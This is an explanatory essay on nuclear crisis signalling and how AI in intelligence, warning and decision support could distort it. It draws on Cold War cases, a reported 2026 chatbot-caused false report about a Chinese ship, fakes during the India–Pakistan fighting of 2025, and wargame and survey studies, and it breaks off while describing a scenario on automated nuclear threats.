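# Nuclear crisis signalling and how AI could distort it

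## How states signal resolve in a nuclear crisis

In a nuclear crisis, states use alerts, deployments and statements as signals to change what a nuclear-armed rival believes about their intentions, including what they will fight over and where they will stop. Most of these signals concern resolve, the willingness to accept losses and risk rather than back down, though a state can also signal restraint, for instance by leaving its bombers on the ground. The theory of signalling dates from the Cold War, and analysts have returned to it because militaries are bringing artificial intelligence into intelligence, early warning and advice to commanders. They worry that AI could cause signals to be misread or faked, or speed up the exchange until nobody has time to correct a mistake, though humans made serious errors of this kind long before such software existed.

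### Why a nuclear threat is hard to believe

During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy's central question was how far the Soviet Union would go, more than what its missiles could do, according to military scholars quoted in Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions*. Moscow had the same question about Kennedy, and neither side could settle it by threats alone. The difficulty is credibility, which is how likely the target thinks the other side is to carry out a threat or promise. If both sides have a second-strike capability (the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack), whoever starts a nuclear war can expect to die in it. Threatening to start one over a disputed city is therefore a threat of suicide, which the target may reasonably ignore. Threats on behalf of allies are even harder to believe. Schwartz and Horowitz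 (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, recall Charles de Gaulle's doubt that the United States would "trade New York for Paris".

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) described how a state can make a credible threat without threatening to choose war. It can take steps that raise the risk of war starting without anyone choosing it, through a false alarm, an accident, or a series of responses that neither government foresees. Schelling called this the threat that leaves something to chance, and illustrated it with two people in a rowing boat. If one threatens to tip the boat and drown them both unless the other rows, the other will not believe him, but may well row if he starts rocking the boat.

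Deliberately raising the risk of war also lets a state choose how large a risk to threaten. If a state threatens certain war and its rival advances anyway, it must fight or lose face, whereas a state that threatens a one-in-twenty chance of war has, as Schelling puts it, nineteen-to-one odds of escaping. Surviving one such crisis does not show that the danger was imaginary, any more than surviving a round of Russian roulette does. A government cannot raise the risk by announcing that it has risen, so the method works only by making an unwanted war more likely.

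The other remedy is commitment, in which the threatener makes itself unable to back down. The usual illustration is the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If neither swerves, both die. If one driver throws the steering wheel out of the window, only the other can still swerve. This fails if the other driver does not see it happen, and both die if they do it at the same time. Governments have used milder forms of commitment. Schelling mentions staking national honour on a promise and stationing troops as a "trip wire" across an enemy's path. The Soviet Dead Hand, a semi-automatic system for nuclear retaliation, partly removed the option of backing down.

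Some scholars doubt that these devices make nuclear threats credible. Schwartz and Horowitz describe sceptics, including the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, who find little evidence that states can use nuclear weapons to coerce others except in self-defence.

### Costly signals and trusted evidence

A bluffing state can issue the same warning as a state that means it. To show that it is not bluffing, a state can send a costly signal, one that a bluffing state would find too expensive or too risky to send. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, by the political scientist James Fearon (1997), distinguishes two kinds. A leader can tie hands by creating a penalty that applies only if the leader later fails to follow through, typically imposed by voters at home. Or a leader can sink costs by spending money and effort up front, for example on a mobilisation.

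The United States signalled resolve in two ways during the Cuban missile crisis. On 22 October 1962, Kennedy said on television that the United States would treat any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against a country in the Western Hemisphere as a Soviet attack, and would retaliate in full against the Soviet Union. The threat did him no immediate harm, but would have damaged him badly if he had been challenged and done nothing. Meanwhile, Strategic Air Command kept dozens of nuclear-armed B-52 bombers in the air around the clock, which used up fuel and exhausted the crews regardless of what Moscow did next.

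Real military moves tend to combine spending money with tying a government's hands. A president who has sent up bombers in public view would be embarrassed to recall them, and keeping them in the air adds some of the risk of accident that Schelling described. Still, the difference matters when a government has misunderstood its rival. If it has only spent money, it can stop once it learns of the mistake, but tying its hands removes that option.

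Robert Jervis, another political scientist, examined the same exchange from the observer's side in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). He separated signals, which honest and lying states can both send, from indices, which observers trust because they think the other side cannot easily manipulate them. A foreign minister's warning is a signal, while an order to load warheads, intercepted without the sender's knowledge, is an index. An index keeps its value only while observers believe it is hard to manipulate, and a state that learns which truck movements the other side's analysts watch for can stage them.

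*Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (Jervis, 1976) describes how leaders misread other states. They fit new information to what they already believe. They see the rival as more unified and deliberate than it is, so an accident or a local commander's initiative looks like a plan. They also assume that their own peaceful intentions are obvious, so the rival's alarm looks like pretence or aggression. When two governments misread each other in these ways, a spiral can follow. One takes a precaution, and the other reads it as preparation for attack and takes its own. The first knows that its original move was defensive, so it concludes that the rival is hostile. Each step is an inadvertent escalation, meaning that the side taking it did not expect the other to see it as escalation. Jervis did not think every conflict worked this way. Reassurance helps to end a spiral but encourages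 a real aggressor, and a government in a crisis often cannot tell which it faces.

### October 1973: an alert meant to be noticed

In October 1973 Egypt and Israel were at war and a ceasefire was failing. On the night of the 24th the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Nixon proposing that American and Soviet troops enforce the ceasefire together, and added that the Soviet Union might otherwise have to consider acting alone. Henry Kissinger and other senior officials, meeting without Nixon, raised American forces to DEFCON 3, the third of five US alert levels. They also alerted the 82nd Airborne Division and recalled B-52s from Guam. They planned no announcement. In Jervis's terms, the alert was a signal designed to work like an index, because Soviet intelligence would see the preparations and Soviet leaders would presumably believe their own intelligence sooner than a speech.

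No Soviet troops went to Egypt, and Kissinger considered the alert a success. But Victor Israelyan, a Soviet diplomat who attended Politburo meetings during the war, later said that the leadership had not intended to send troops and could not understand what the alert had to do with Brezhnev's letter. By his account, some of those present wanted to mobilise in response, but Brezhnev preferred to do nothing. Egypt's decision to accept a United Nations force without superpower troops then removed the reason for a confrontation. If Israelyan is right, Soviet leaders noticed the alert, as Washington intended, but did not understand what it meant, and the crisis ended partly because Brezhnev chose not to respond.

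### Able Archer 83: an exercise taken as a threat

Ten years later Soviet forces reacted to Able Archer, an annual NATO exercise in which headquarters staff rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. NATO had not meant it as a signal. The 1983 exercise came after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard on 1 September, and shortly before the United States was due to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany. The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, believed that these missiles could reach Soviet territory in about six minutes.

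NATO's planners knew that Moscow was nervous. *The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020) reports that the National Security Council kept President Reagan, the vice-president and the Joint Chiefs of Staff out of the exercise to show that it was only a rehearsal. Other details made it look less like one. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) lists new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, aircraft that taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads, and, in the wider series of manoeuvres, a radio-silent airlift of 19,000 soldiers.

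The best account of the Soviet reaction is *End of Tour Report Addendum* by Leonard Perroots (1989), who was the intelligence chief of the US air forces in Europe in 1983. He wrote that on 2 November that year, Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany went on heightened alert, with orders to arm one squadron in each regiment and hold it ready to fly within 30 minutes. If applied throughout, the order covered at least 108 aircraft. A particularly strong index was one squadron's request to leave off its jamming pods because of an unexpected weight problem, from which Perroots's analysts inferred that it was loading weapons it had never loaded before.

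Perroots told his commander that the evidence was too thin to justify raising the real American alert. A report that another Soviet air army had made "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons" reached him only in December. He later admitted that he was unsure what he would have advised had he known this at the time. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board based on more than 75 interviews, credits the officers in charge with acting correctly "out of instinct, not informed guidance". A better-informed officer might have ordered a precautionary alert, which Soviet analysts would have taken as confirmation of the attack they feared.

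Those analysts had been looking for confirmation since 1981, when Andropov, then head of the KGB, made warning of a nuclear strike the agency's main objective. The effort was called RYaN or VRYAN, from the Russian for a (surprise) nuclear missile attack. The National Security Archive (2018), a research centre in Washington, describes a February 1983 directive that required KGB stations abroad to report on indicators including evacuation sites, blood bank stocks and the activities of church leaders. Many of these would have been very poor indicators of an attack.

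VRYAN also had a computer model, an early decision-support system (software that gathers or ranks information for a human who decides). According to the Advisory Board, it was meant to measure the balance of power and warn when Soviet strength had fallen so far that a pre-emptive attack might be justified. Jones and colleagues say its database held 40,000 weighted factors, including indicators reported by agents, and that by 1984 it rated Soviet power at 45 percent of American power. Some of the information entered into it was unsound. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, said that stations had to report alarming information even when they doubted it. According to Perroots, the London station ignored headquarters' requests for signs of war until it saw that Moscow was serious, and then sent reports that Gordievsky thought might have added to Moscow's fear.

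The case for calling this automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over contrary evidence, is weak. The Advisory Board's findings, as quoted in Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program*, include no sign that the Politburo acted on the model's results. Miles calls the project research and development. The KGB did not settle its list of 292 indicators until 1986, and East Germany's foreign intelligence chief thought it a waste of time. The 45 percent figure dates from the year after the exercise, so it cannot explain the alert of November 1983.

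### How dangerous was 1983?

American intelligence analysts concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of war. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board rejected that conclusion in 1990 and wrote that the United States might have put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". A CIA study (1997) also concluded that genuine fear explained the Soviet alarm better than disinformation did.

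Miles, who worked from Warsaw Pact archives, thinks the near miss is a myth. East German officers had described the exercise script in advance and regarded the exercise as a rehearsal. The first Politburo meeting afterwards dealt only with domestic business. The Soviet alert also ended on 9 November, the day the scenario moved to nuclear use, which would be odd if the Soviets had feared a real attack.

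Both camps cite Viktor Yesin of the Soviet rocket forces. He told interviewers that his units went on combat alert while the chief of the General Staff followed the exercise. He also said that commanders knew it was an exercise, which is compatible with the alert. The National Security Archive takes the scare seriously but finds no evidence that a Soviet launch was imminent.

The evidence for the air alert looks solid, because it comes from intercepts and a secret alert would have had little propaganda value. Miles reads the Soviet measures partly as a reminder to Washington of Soviet readiness, but American intelligence took a week to notice that Soviet aircraft had stopped flying, a long delay if the measures were meant as a signal. The evidence that the Soviet leadership came close to striking first is much weaker, since it relies on Gordievsky, who did not know about the alert. In a report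 released by the National Security Archive (2025), the CIA acknowledged that it did not know how far the scare reflected real fear of imminent war.

### What false reports do to a belief

A small calculation shows why bad reporting harms honest signallers as well as observers. The numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose an observer puts the probability that a rival is resolved at 0.30. A resolved rival would disperse its missile launchers with probability 0.8, and an unresolved one would do so as a bluff with probability 0.2. If the observer sees the launchers disperse, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

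0.30 × 0.8 / (0.30 × 0.8 + 0.70 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

Now suppose that when the launchers stay put, someone reports a dispersal anyway a quarter of the time. A resolved rival then generates a report with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.85, and an unresolved one with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.40. The correct belief after a report is lower:

0.30 × 0.85 / (0.30 × 0.85 + 0.70 × 0.40) = 0.255 / 0.535 ≈ 0.48

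An observer who doesn't know about the errors still raises their estimate to 0.63, and may take precautions that the rival will read as hostile. If they know about the errors, they raise it only to 0.48, even when the launchers really did move, because they can't tell a true report from a false one.

The sender cannot easily make up the loss by choosing a signal that unresolved states are less likely to send. Even if every resolved state dispersed its launchers and no unresolved state did, with this much false reporting a report would raise the observer's belief only to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.25), or 0.63, the same level an ordinary signal reached when the reports were reliable. To raise the belief further, the sender has to give the observer a second way to check.

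## False readings and faked evidence in two recent crises

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the American military prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a report that it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The report was wrong because of a chatbot's error, and the military came close to acting on its own mistake. A year earlier, India and Pakistan had fought for four days and exchanged threats while many different sources spread fabricated and mislabelled footage and false rumours about a nuclear site.

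### The Chinese ship

Lillis and Cohen first reported the story for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026). An analyst at Special Operations Command had intelligence about the ship's manifest, the document that lists its cargo. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), the analyst entered this material into a chatbot, which combined information from open sources with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other emissions) and misidentified the cargo.

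Next, the analyst had AI write up this conclusion as an ordinary intelligence report, and circulated it. This may have done as much harm as the first use, because a colleague might ask where a chatbot's answer came from, but a report in the usual format looks as though someone has already checked its sources.

Mixing the sources could have had a similar effect. When a public shipping record and a secret intercept support the same conclusion, analysts normally become more confident, because two independent sources are unlikely to make the same mistake. But if the chatbot supplied the link between them, their agreement is only as reliable as the chatbot's guess. It is not known whether this happened. Keating (2026) points out in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that CNN did not explain exactly how the analyst used AI to reach the conclusion, or how officials eventually found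 the error.

Only just before the planned operation did officials look into the report, discover that the analyst had used AI, and stop. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), which quotes CNN at length, reports that two of CNN's four sources said armed personnel were preparing to board the ship. One of those two and one other source said military planes were in the air.

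CNN's story depends entirely on those four people, whom it did not name. One of them called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war", but the claim about war is a guess about how China would have reacted. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that CNN also did not specify where the ship was bound. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions.

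Three senators demanded investigations within days, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026). Law360's *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* describes a letter in which Democratic lawmakers worried that the Pentagon had prioritized adopting AI over governing it. The demands show that the senators took the story seriously, but they do not independently confirm it. CNN's sources also said that similar errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community, according to Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026).

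Beijing had sent no signal for Washington to misread, but a boarding would have sent Beijing an unintended one. Chinese leaders would have seen armed Americans seize a Chinese ship during a war. Because seizing it would be dangerous, they would probably have taken it as a costly signal of hostility, while American officials would have thought they were stopping a shipment. If China had then responded with force, each government would have blamed the other for starting the fighting.

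Something similar happened in 1993 without any AI. American intelligence concluded that the Chinese container ship *Yinhe* was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The US Navy shadowed the ship for weeks while China denied the charge. Saudi officials then inspected the cargo at Dammam, with American advisers present, and found none of the chemicals. The affair infuriated Beijing but led to no fighting, which is some reason to doubt that a boarding in 2026 would have started a war. But nobody stormed the *Yinhe*, and the long stand-off left time to check the intelligence.

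### Automation bias and the Petrov alarm

Keating calls the ship incident an apparent textbook example of automation bias, or undue trust in a machine's output. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave people a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually but not always right. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to flag, and followed its advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, while over-trust appeared among those who knew a little more.

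On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported one missile launch from the United States and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the early-warning centre, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later said that he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, that he did not trust the new system, and that ground radar showed nothing. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the alarm. Popular accounts that credit Petrov alone with saving the world probably overstate his role. Pavel Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, has argued that Soviet leaders would not have launched on a satellite alarm alone.

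Petrov knew that a machine had raised the alarm, and he had a second instrument to check it against. The American officials who received the ship report apparently had neither advantage until they went looking. Automation bias describes the analyst's mistake well, assuming CNN's account is right. It doesn't fit the officials' mistake, because they trusted the report as ordinary intelligence and did not know a machine was involved.

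Such reports were sometimes wrong before chatbots. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who runs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating that "we always had bad intel officers" who did not question where their data came from. Schneider thinks AI makes this problem worse, because it is easier to feel confident in an assessment and harder to see what it is based on.

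### Better sensing and the fear of a first strike

Public discussion of AI and nuclear weapons has focused on the decision to launch. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of that decision. Such a rule would not have affected the ship incident, in which humans made every decision. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* argues more generally that AI could create false confidence in the information that reaches leaders. It calls for governments to examine conventional sensors and intelligence systems as well as nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that warn of attack and carry orders to nuclear forces.

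Accurate information can also frighten a nuclear-armed state. Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn describe this problem in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018), published by the research organisation RAND. Many nuclear missiles survive by hiding, on trucks or in submarines. If a rival could find them by using AI to combine satellite images, radar and other data, their owner might lose its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. In a crisis, it would then be tempted to scatter its launchers early or to fire on warning of an attack. The rival might well read the scattering as preparation for war.

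An attacker would need nearly perfect tracking to destroy all of a state's mobile launchers. Suppose the state has 20, and the attacker can find and destroy each one with probability 0.90, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 20 is 0.90²⁰, or about 12 percent. If the probability for each launcher rises to 0.99, that chance rises to about 82 percent. Decoys or a single weakness in the software could still make the attack fail. This is a fairly strong argument that AI will not easily let an attacker disarm a competent nuclear power. It is less reassuring to the owner of the launchers, who cannot inspect the attacker's software and may assume the worst. Geist and Lohn likewise argued that a state need only believe the capability exists for it to be destabilising.

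Tracking some military targets already takes few resources. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes an Iran-linked actor who used Anthropic's model Claude to help build a system for identifying and following American naval positions from public information, including transponder identifiers and queries for commercial satellite images. A surface ship that broadcasts its position is far easier to track than a submarine or a hidden launcher, so this case provides little evidence about whether second-strike forces can be tracked.

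Decision-support systems raise a different worry, which Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer examined for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025). A commander may be unable to tell what produced a system's recommendation, and may have no time to find out in a crisis. The danger exists even if the software is for conventional war, because a conventional strike can hit something the other side regards as part of its nuclear forces.

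The war with Iran provides a non-nuclear example of bad data in a targeting system. On the first day of the war, an American strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Keating reports that outdated data in the system was the likely cause, and that questions remain about the role of Maven, the Pentagon's AI command-and-control software. Palantir, which makes Maven, has since added upgrades meant to make it recheck the underlying intelligence before it recommends a target.

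That upgrade illustrates the best reply to these worries, which is that AI could also catch mistakes. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024), Michael Depp and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security accepted that AI could help people process warning data and so give leaders more time to think. But AI systems can fail unpredictably in situations unlike those in their training data, and there is no data from real nuclear attacks to train on.

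Both sides of this argument seem right about different tasks. Software that compares an alarm with other sensors, or flags a claim that has only one source, could have helped both Petrov and the officials who received the ship report. Software that declares that an attack is under way is much harder to test. Better launch warning also need not threaten anyone's forces, since a satellite that detects a rising missile's heat does not reveal where the other launchers are hiding. Better analysis of launcher movements is more of a problem, because a state can use it to reassure itself or to plan a first strike.

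### India and Pakistan, May 2025

On 7 May 2025 India struck targets in Pakistan in retaliation for an attack that had killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. By the ceasefire on 10 May, Indian missiles had hit several Pakistani air bases. One was Nur Khan, near the headquarters of the organisation that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Another was at Sargodha, near the Kirana Hills, where outside analysts suspect that Pakistan may store warheads.

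When SIPRI publicised its yearbook a month later, its researcher Matt Korda warned that strikes on nuclear-related military infrastructure and third-party disinformation had together "risked turning a conventional conflict into a nuclear crisis". Korda did not single out AI-generated disinformation.

There was also at least one real nuclear signal, which was itself confusing. On 10 May Pakistan's military said the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which oversees the nuclear arsenal. The defence minister, Khawaja Asif, then said no meeting had taken place or was scheduled. Indian officials had to decide whether this was a threat, a retraction or a muddle, while social media filled with false reports.

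AI certainly made some of the fakes. The best known was a deepfake, a realistic AI-altered video, in which Pakistan's military spokesman, Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, appeared to admit the loss of two fighter jets. It drew roughly 700,000 views on X, according to *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War Between India and Pakistan* (2025) by the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, an American research group. Of the 437 misleading X posts the group collected, only 73 carried a correction from the platform's users.

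Much of the other false evidence was made without AI. People passed off the 2020 explosion in Beirut as a Pakistani missile attack, and scenes from the video game *Arma 3* as real combat. Indian television channels announced that the navy had destroyed the port of Karachi, which it had not attacked, and people shared footage of a plane crash in Philadelphia as proof. A false story on national television probably mattered more than any deepfake on X, though nobody has measured this properly.

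The most dangerous rumour was that India had hit a nuclear store in the Kirana Hills and caused a radiation leak. A forged Pakistani safety bulletin seemed to confirm it. An Indian air marshal denied that India had struck the site, and the International Atomic Energy Agency said that no Pakistani nuclear facility had leaked radiation. AI use in making the bulletin has not been established, and a word processor would have been enough. The rumour peaked after the ceasefire. If it had spread on the night of the air base strikes, Pakistani commanders might have had to rule out an attack on their arsenal while missiles were still landing.

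Chatbots also made errors. AFP found that Grok, the chatbot on X, had identified old footage from Khartoum airport in Sudan as a missile strike on Nur Khan. Users had asked it to check the video and, like the analyst with the manifest, got a confident but wrong answer.

No official on either side is publicly known to have ordered a strike or changed an alert level because of a fake, but officials did use doubtful material in public. When CNN asked Asif for evidence that Pakistan had shot down Indian jets, he said it was all over social media. India later acknowledged losing aircraft, so his claim may have been true despite the poor evidence. On 15 May the foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, praised the air force in the Senate by quoting a *Daily Telegraph* front page that turned out to be an AI-made fake. The fighting was over by then, so the main result was embarrassment, but whoever prepared a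 senior minister's speech had failed to catch the fake. A worse case could remain secret for some time, as the ship incident did for months.

### What the remedies would have changed

Earlier source checks would have made the largest difference to the ship incident, which a late check stopped. An analyst who had to list the evidence for each claim and mark what a chatbot had contributed would have exposed the problem before any aircraft took off. Schuler notes that American military and intelligence organisations use different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI output. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times* that quotes two experts and no official, includes a recommendation from the Chinese technologist Tian Feng to check information against several sources.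 Commanders may not have time for such checks when automated forces are involved, but a cargo ship moves slowly enough to allow them. In the India–Pakistan case, television producers had the greatest need to check their material, and a reverse image search would have exposed the Beirut footage in minutes.

Digital signatures would have helped against only some of the fakes. A military spokesman's office can sign its videos with a secret key, and anyone can then verify that a video came from that office and that nobody has altered it. If Pakistan's military had done this routinely, journalists could have rejected the Chaudhry deepfake quickly because it lacked the signature. The method is much weaker against supposed eyewitness footage, since nobody expects a bystander's video to carry a government signature. It would not have helped with the report about the Chinese ship, because that report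 did come from a real analyst at a real command.

On the afternoon of 10 May, Pakistan's director general of military operations called his Indian counterpart on a hotline, and they agreed to stop firing at five o'clock Indian time. The same line could have carried a denial of the radiation rumour. Under a 2007 agreement, each country is also to notify the other of a nuclear weapons accident that could cause fallout.

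A call to Beijing about the ship would have been more useful after a boarding, when American officials needed to explain the mistake, than before it. China would have denied the charge beforehand whether or not it was true, and in 1993 Washington had not believed its denial about the *Yinhe*. A hotline can prove who is speaking, but that does not make a denial more credible. Even after a boarding, a call would have helped only if someone in Beijing answered. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Shen Yi of Fudan University, the other expert in Feng, argued for joint mechanisms to keep technical failures from becoming security crises, and said that these need not involve sharing algorithms or military models.

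Fail-safe reviews are official searches for ways a nuclear weapons system could fail, such as through a false warning or an unauthorised order. The United States carried out one in the early 1990s, and Congress required another in 2021. A review of the usual kind would have missed both cases, because neither the chatbot nor the Indian television channels were part of a nuclear system. A broader review, along the lines the Arms Control Association recommends, could have covered the chatbot. It would have to include the intelligence software of any command able to start a confrontation with a nuclear power, which means checking far more systems than those that control the weapons.

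## Wargames and experiments on automated forces and threats

Officials stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship because they had time to ask where the report came from. They might not have that time in a confrontation where both sides relied on machines for much of the fighting. No two nuclear powers have yet fought that way, so most of the evidence comes from wargames and survey experiments, in which people respond to hypothetical automated forces and threats.

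### RAND's 2020 wargame

Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND ran a wargame for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). In the scenario, China dominates East Asia, the United States, Japan and South Korea try to balance against it, and all sides have AI and autonomous weapons. The crisis was conventional, though China and the United States have nuclear arsenals. The American and Japanese side left most decisions to people and relied largely on uncrewed forces. China let AI make many of its decisions but still crewed many of its ships and submarines because it had been slower to modernise.

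The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research foundation, summarised the moves. China declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States responded with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, China's central AI decision-support system, but this had little effect because the carrier was so old-fashioned. Japan and the United States then held exercises around the Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy, while China only watched.

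China's AI next directed one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans could not see the point of this, and the blockade failed. China turned to unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. China may have thought the risk was low because it had not killed anyone, but its opponents decided it had gone too far and sank a crewed Chinese submarine. China then fired missiles at the fleets around the Senkakus. The fleets withdrew with casualties, and China declared victory. The Americans said they would have considered attacking China's carriers if the game had continued.

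Wong's team had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anyone caring. In an interview for RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong said the first human deaths "really raised the temperature". The Chinese side had apparently treated attacks on uncrewed targets as a limited step, but its opponents responded by killing a crew. This is inadvertent escalation of the kind Jervis described, except that a machine had chosen some of the Chinese side's moves.

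The foundation reports RAND's view that escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and machines do the fighting, and most likely when machines make the decisions and people do the fighting. But the cautious arrangement, with people making the decisions, had a drawback, because it left the United States and Japan reacting to China's moves.

A single game can show that a sequence of events is possible, but not how often it would happen. With a different American team, the submarine might have survived. No system like Laoshi existed, so people had to imagine what it would do. The game is therefore evidence of what defence analysts expect from such machines, which may differ from how the machines would behave.

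### Crewed and uncrewed forces as signals

RAND concluded that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones because a government that loses sailors will be under pressure to retaliate, and its rival knows this. The reasoning is similar to Schelling's trip wire. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg likewise found in *Wargame of Drones* (2022) that players retaliated less strongly for a lost drone than for a lost crew.

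Drones are therefore safer to use in a crisis but weaker as a costly signal, and a rival may be more willing to attack them. RAND also found that replacing crewed forces with uncrewed ones may not look like a weaker security commitment. Both findings can be true if allies care mainly about whether the forces are there, while an attacker thinks about whom it would kill.

Some wargame players signalled resolve by changing how much autonomy their weapons had. This could commit them to following through, since a ship that fires automatically gives its captain less opportunity to hold back. But a rival cannot see a software setting from outside. If the owner has to announce the setting, a bluffing state can announce the same thing.

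### The argument about speed

RAND also reported that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. If two opposing systems respond to each other every two seconds, and an officer needs two minutes to work out what is happening, the systems could exchange 60 responses before the officer intervenes. A government would have no chance to signal restraint by pausing during that time. RAND expects machines to be particularly bad at recognising attempts to de-escalate.

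Schwartz and Horowitz compare this danger to the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market within minutes. Prices began to recover after a futures exchange's safeguards paused trading for five seconds, but two navies in a crisis have no equivalent institution to pause them.

Still, only some military systems need to act that fast. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation puts cyber defence and missile defence in this group, while most decision-support systems and drones that search for targets leave time for people to intervene. Missile defence mainly destroys incoming weapons, so a fast response need not escalate a crisis unless the system misidentifies its target. In 2003 American Patriot batteries misidentified and shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy jet.

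The moves in RAND's game support the worry about misreading better than the worry about speed. A blockade and a submarine campaign leave time to think, and the Americans would probably have found the lone destroyer just as puzzling if they had studied it for a week.

### The CSIS simulations

*Algorithmic Stability*, by researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes a more controlled test. In early 2023, the researchers recruited 29 people with at least ten years of national security experience to advise Green State, whose ally was in a territorial dispute with Purple State. Green and Purple both had second-strike capabilities. The players did not know that the researchers had scripted Purple to escalate in each of three rounds.

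The researchers randomly divided the players between two rooms and gave them the same briefing, except for the intelligence estimate of Purple's AI. Players in one room learned what Purple's AI capabilities were. Those in the other knew that Purple had AI, but not how much it had or how it used it.

CSIS concluded that differing levels of AI had no observable effect on strategy, but its game compared known with unknown AI capabilities, and every player faced a rival that had AI. In the first round, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24. The two groups did not differ significantly in how forceful these choices were or in their later estimates of nuclear risk.

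The one significant difference came in the third round, when Purple attacked Green's early-warning radars, intelligence satellites and main bomber bases with conventional weapons. Players who did not know Purple's AI capabilities chose a more aggressive conventional response, arguing that they should "escalate to de-escalate". Players who knew them chose limited strikes, partly to signal restraint to Purple's leaders and their algorithms.

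Uncertainty about a rival's automated systems could plausibly make people attack with more force. But CSIS reported about six comparisons, and six independent tests would produce at least one significant result about 26 percent of the time even if none of the effects were real. Players in the same room also heard each other's arguments, so one persuasive person could have changed several players' answers.

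The null results are also weak evidence. With 29 people in two groups, a standard test would usually miss any difference smaller than about one standard deviation, a very large effect for this kind of research. The simulations are some evidence against the idea that AI makes every crisis far more dangerous, but they can't rule out a moderate effect.

In their discussions, players wanted to send more reconnaissance aircraft but worried that Purple's AI warning system might not be able to tell a show of resolve from deliberate escalation. They sent the aircraft anyway and relied on diplomats to explain. Some were reluctant to attack Purple's communications because Purple's software might then rely on old data and give worse advice.

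CSIS researchers were less worried about misreading, since wars are rare and software trained on past deployments would probably treat extra reconnaissance as routine. That depends on the warning threshold, which a government can set very low if it fears a surprise attack more than a false alarm.

### Automated nuclear threats

Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz studied a different use of automation, in which a state gives a machine the power to launch nuclear weapons so that others will believe its threats. A leader might refuse at the last moment to start a suicidal war, but a computer would not hold back for that reason unless someone had programmed it to. Handing over the launch decision is therefore an extreme way of tying hands.

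In their scenario, Russia has invaded Estonia in 2030 and Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. In the ambiguous version, he does not mention nuclear weapons. In the explicit version, he threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries, and he keeps the decision to launch. In the automated version, Russia's AI would launch the weapon if early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. For both nuclear threats, respondents read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

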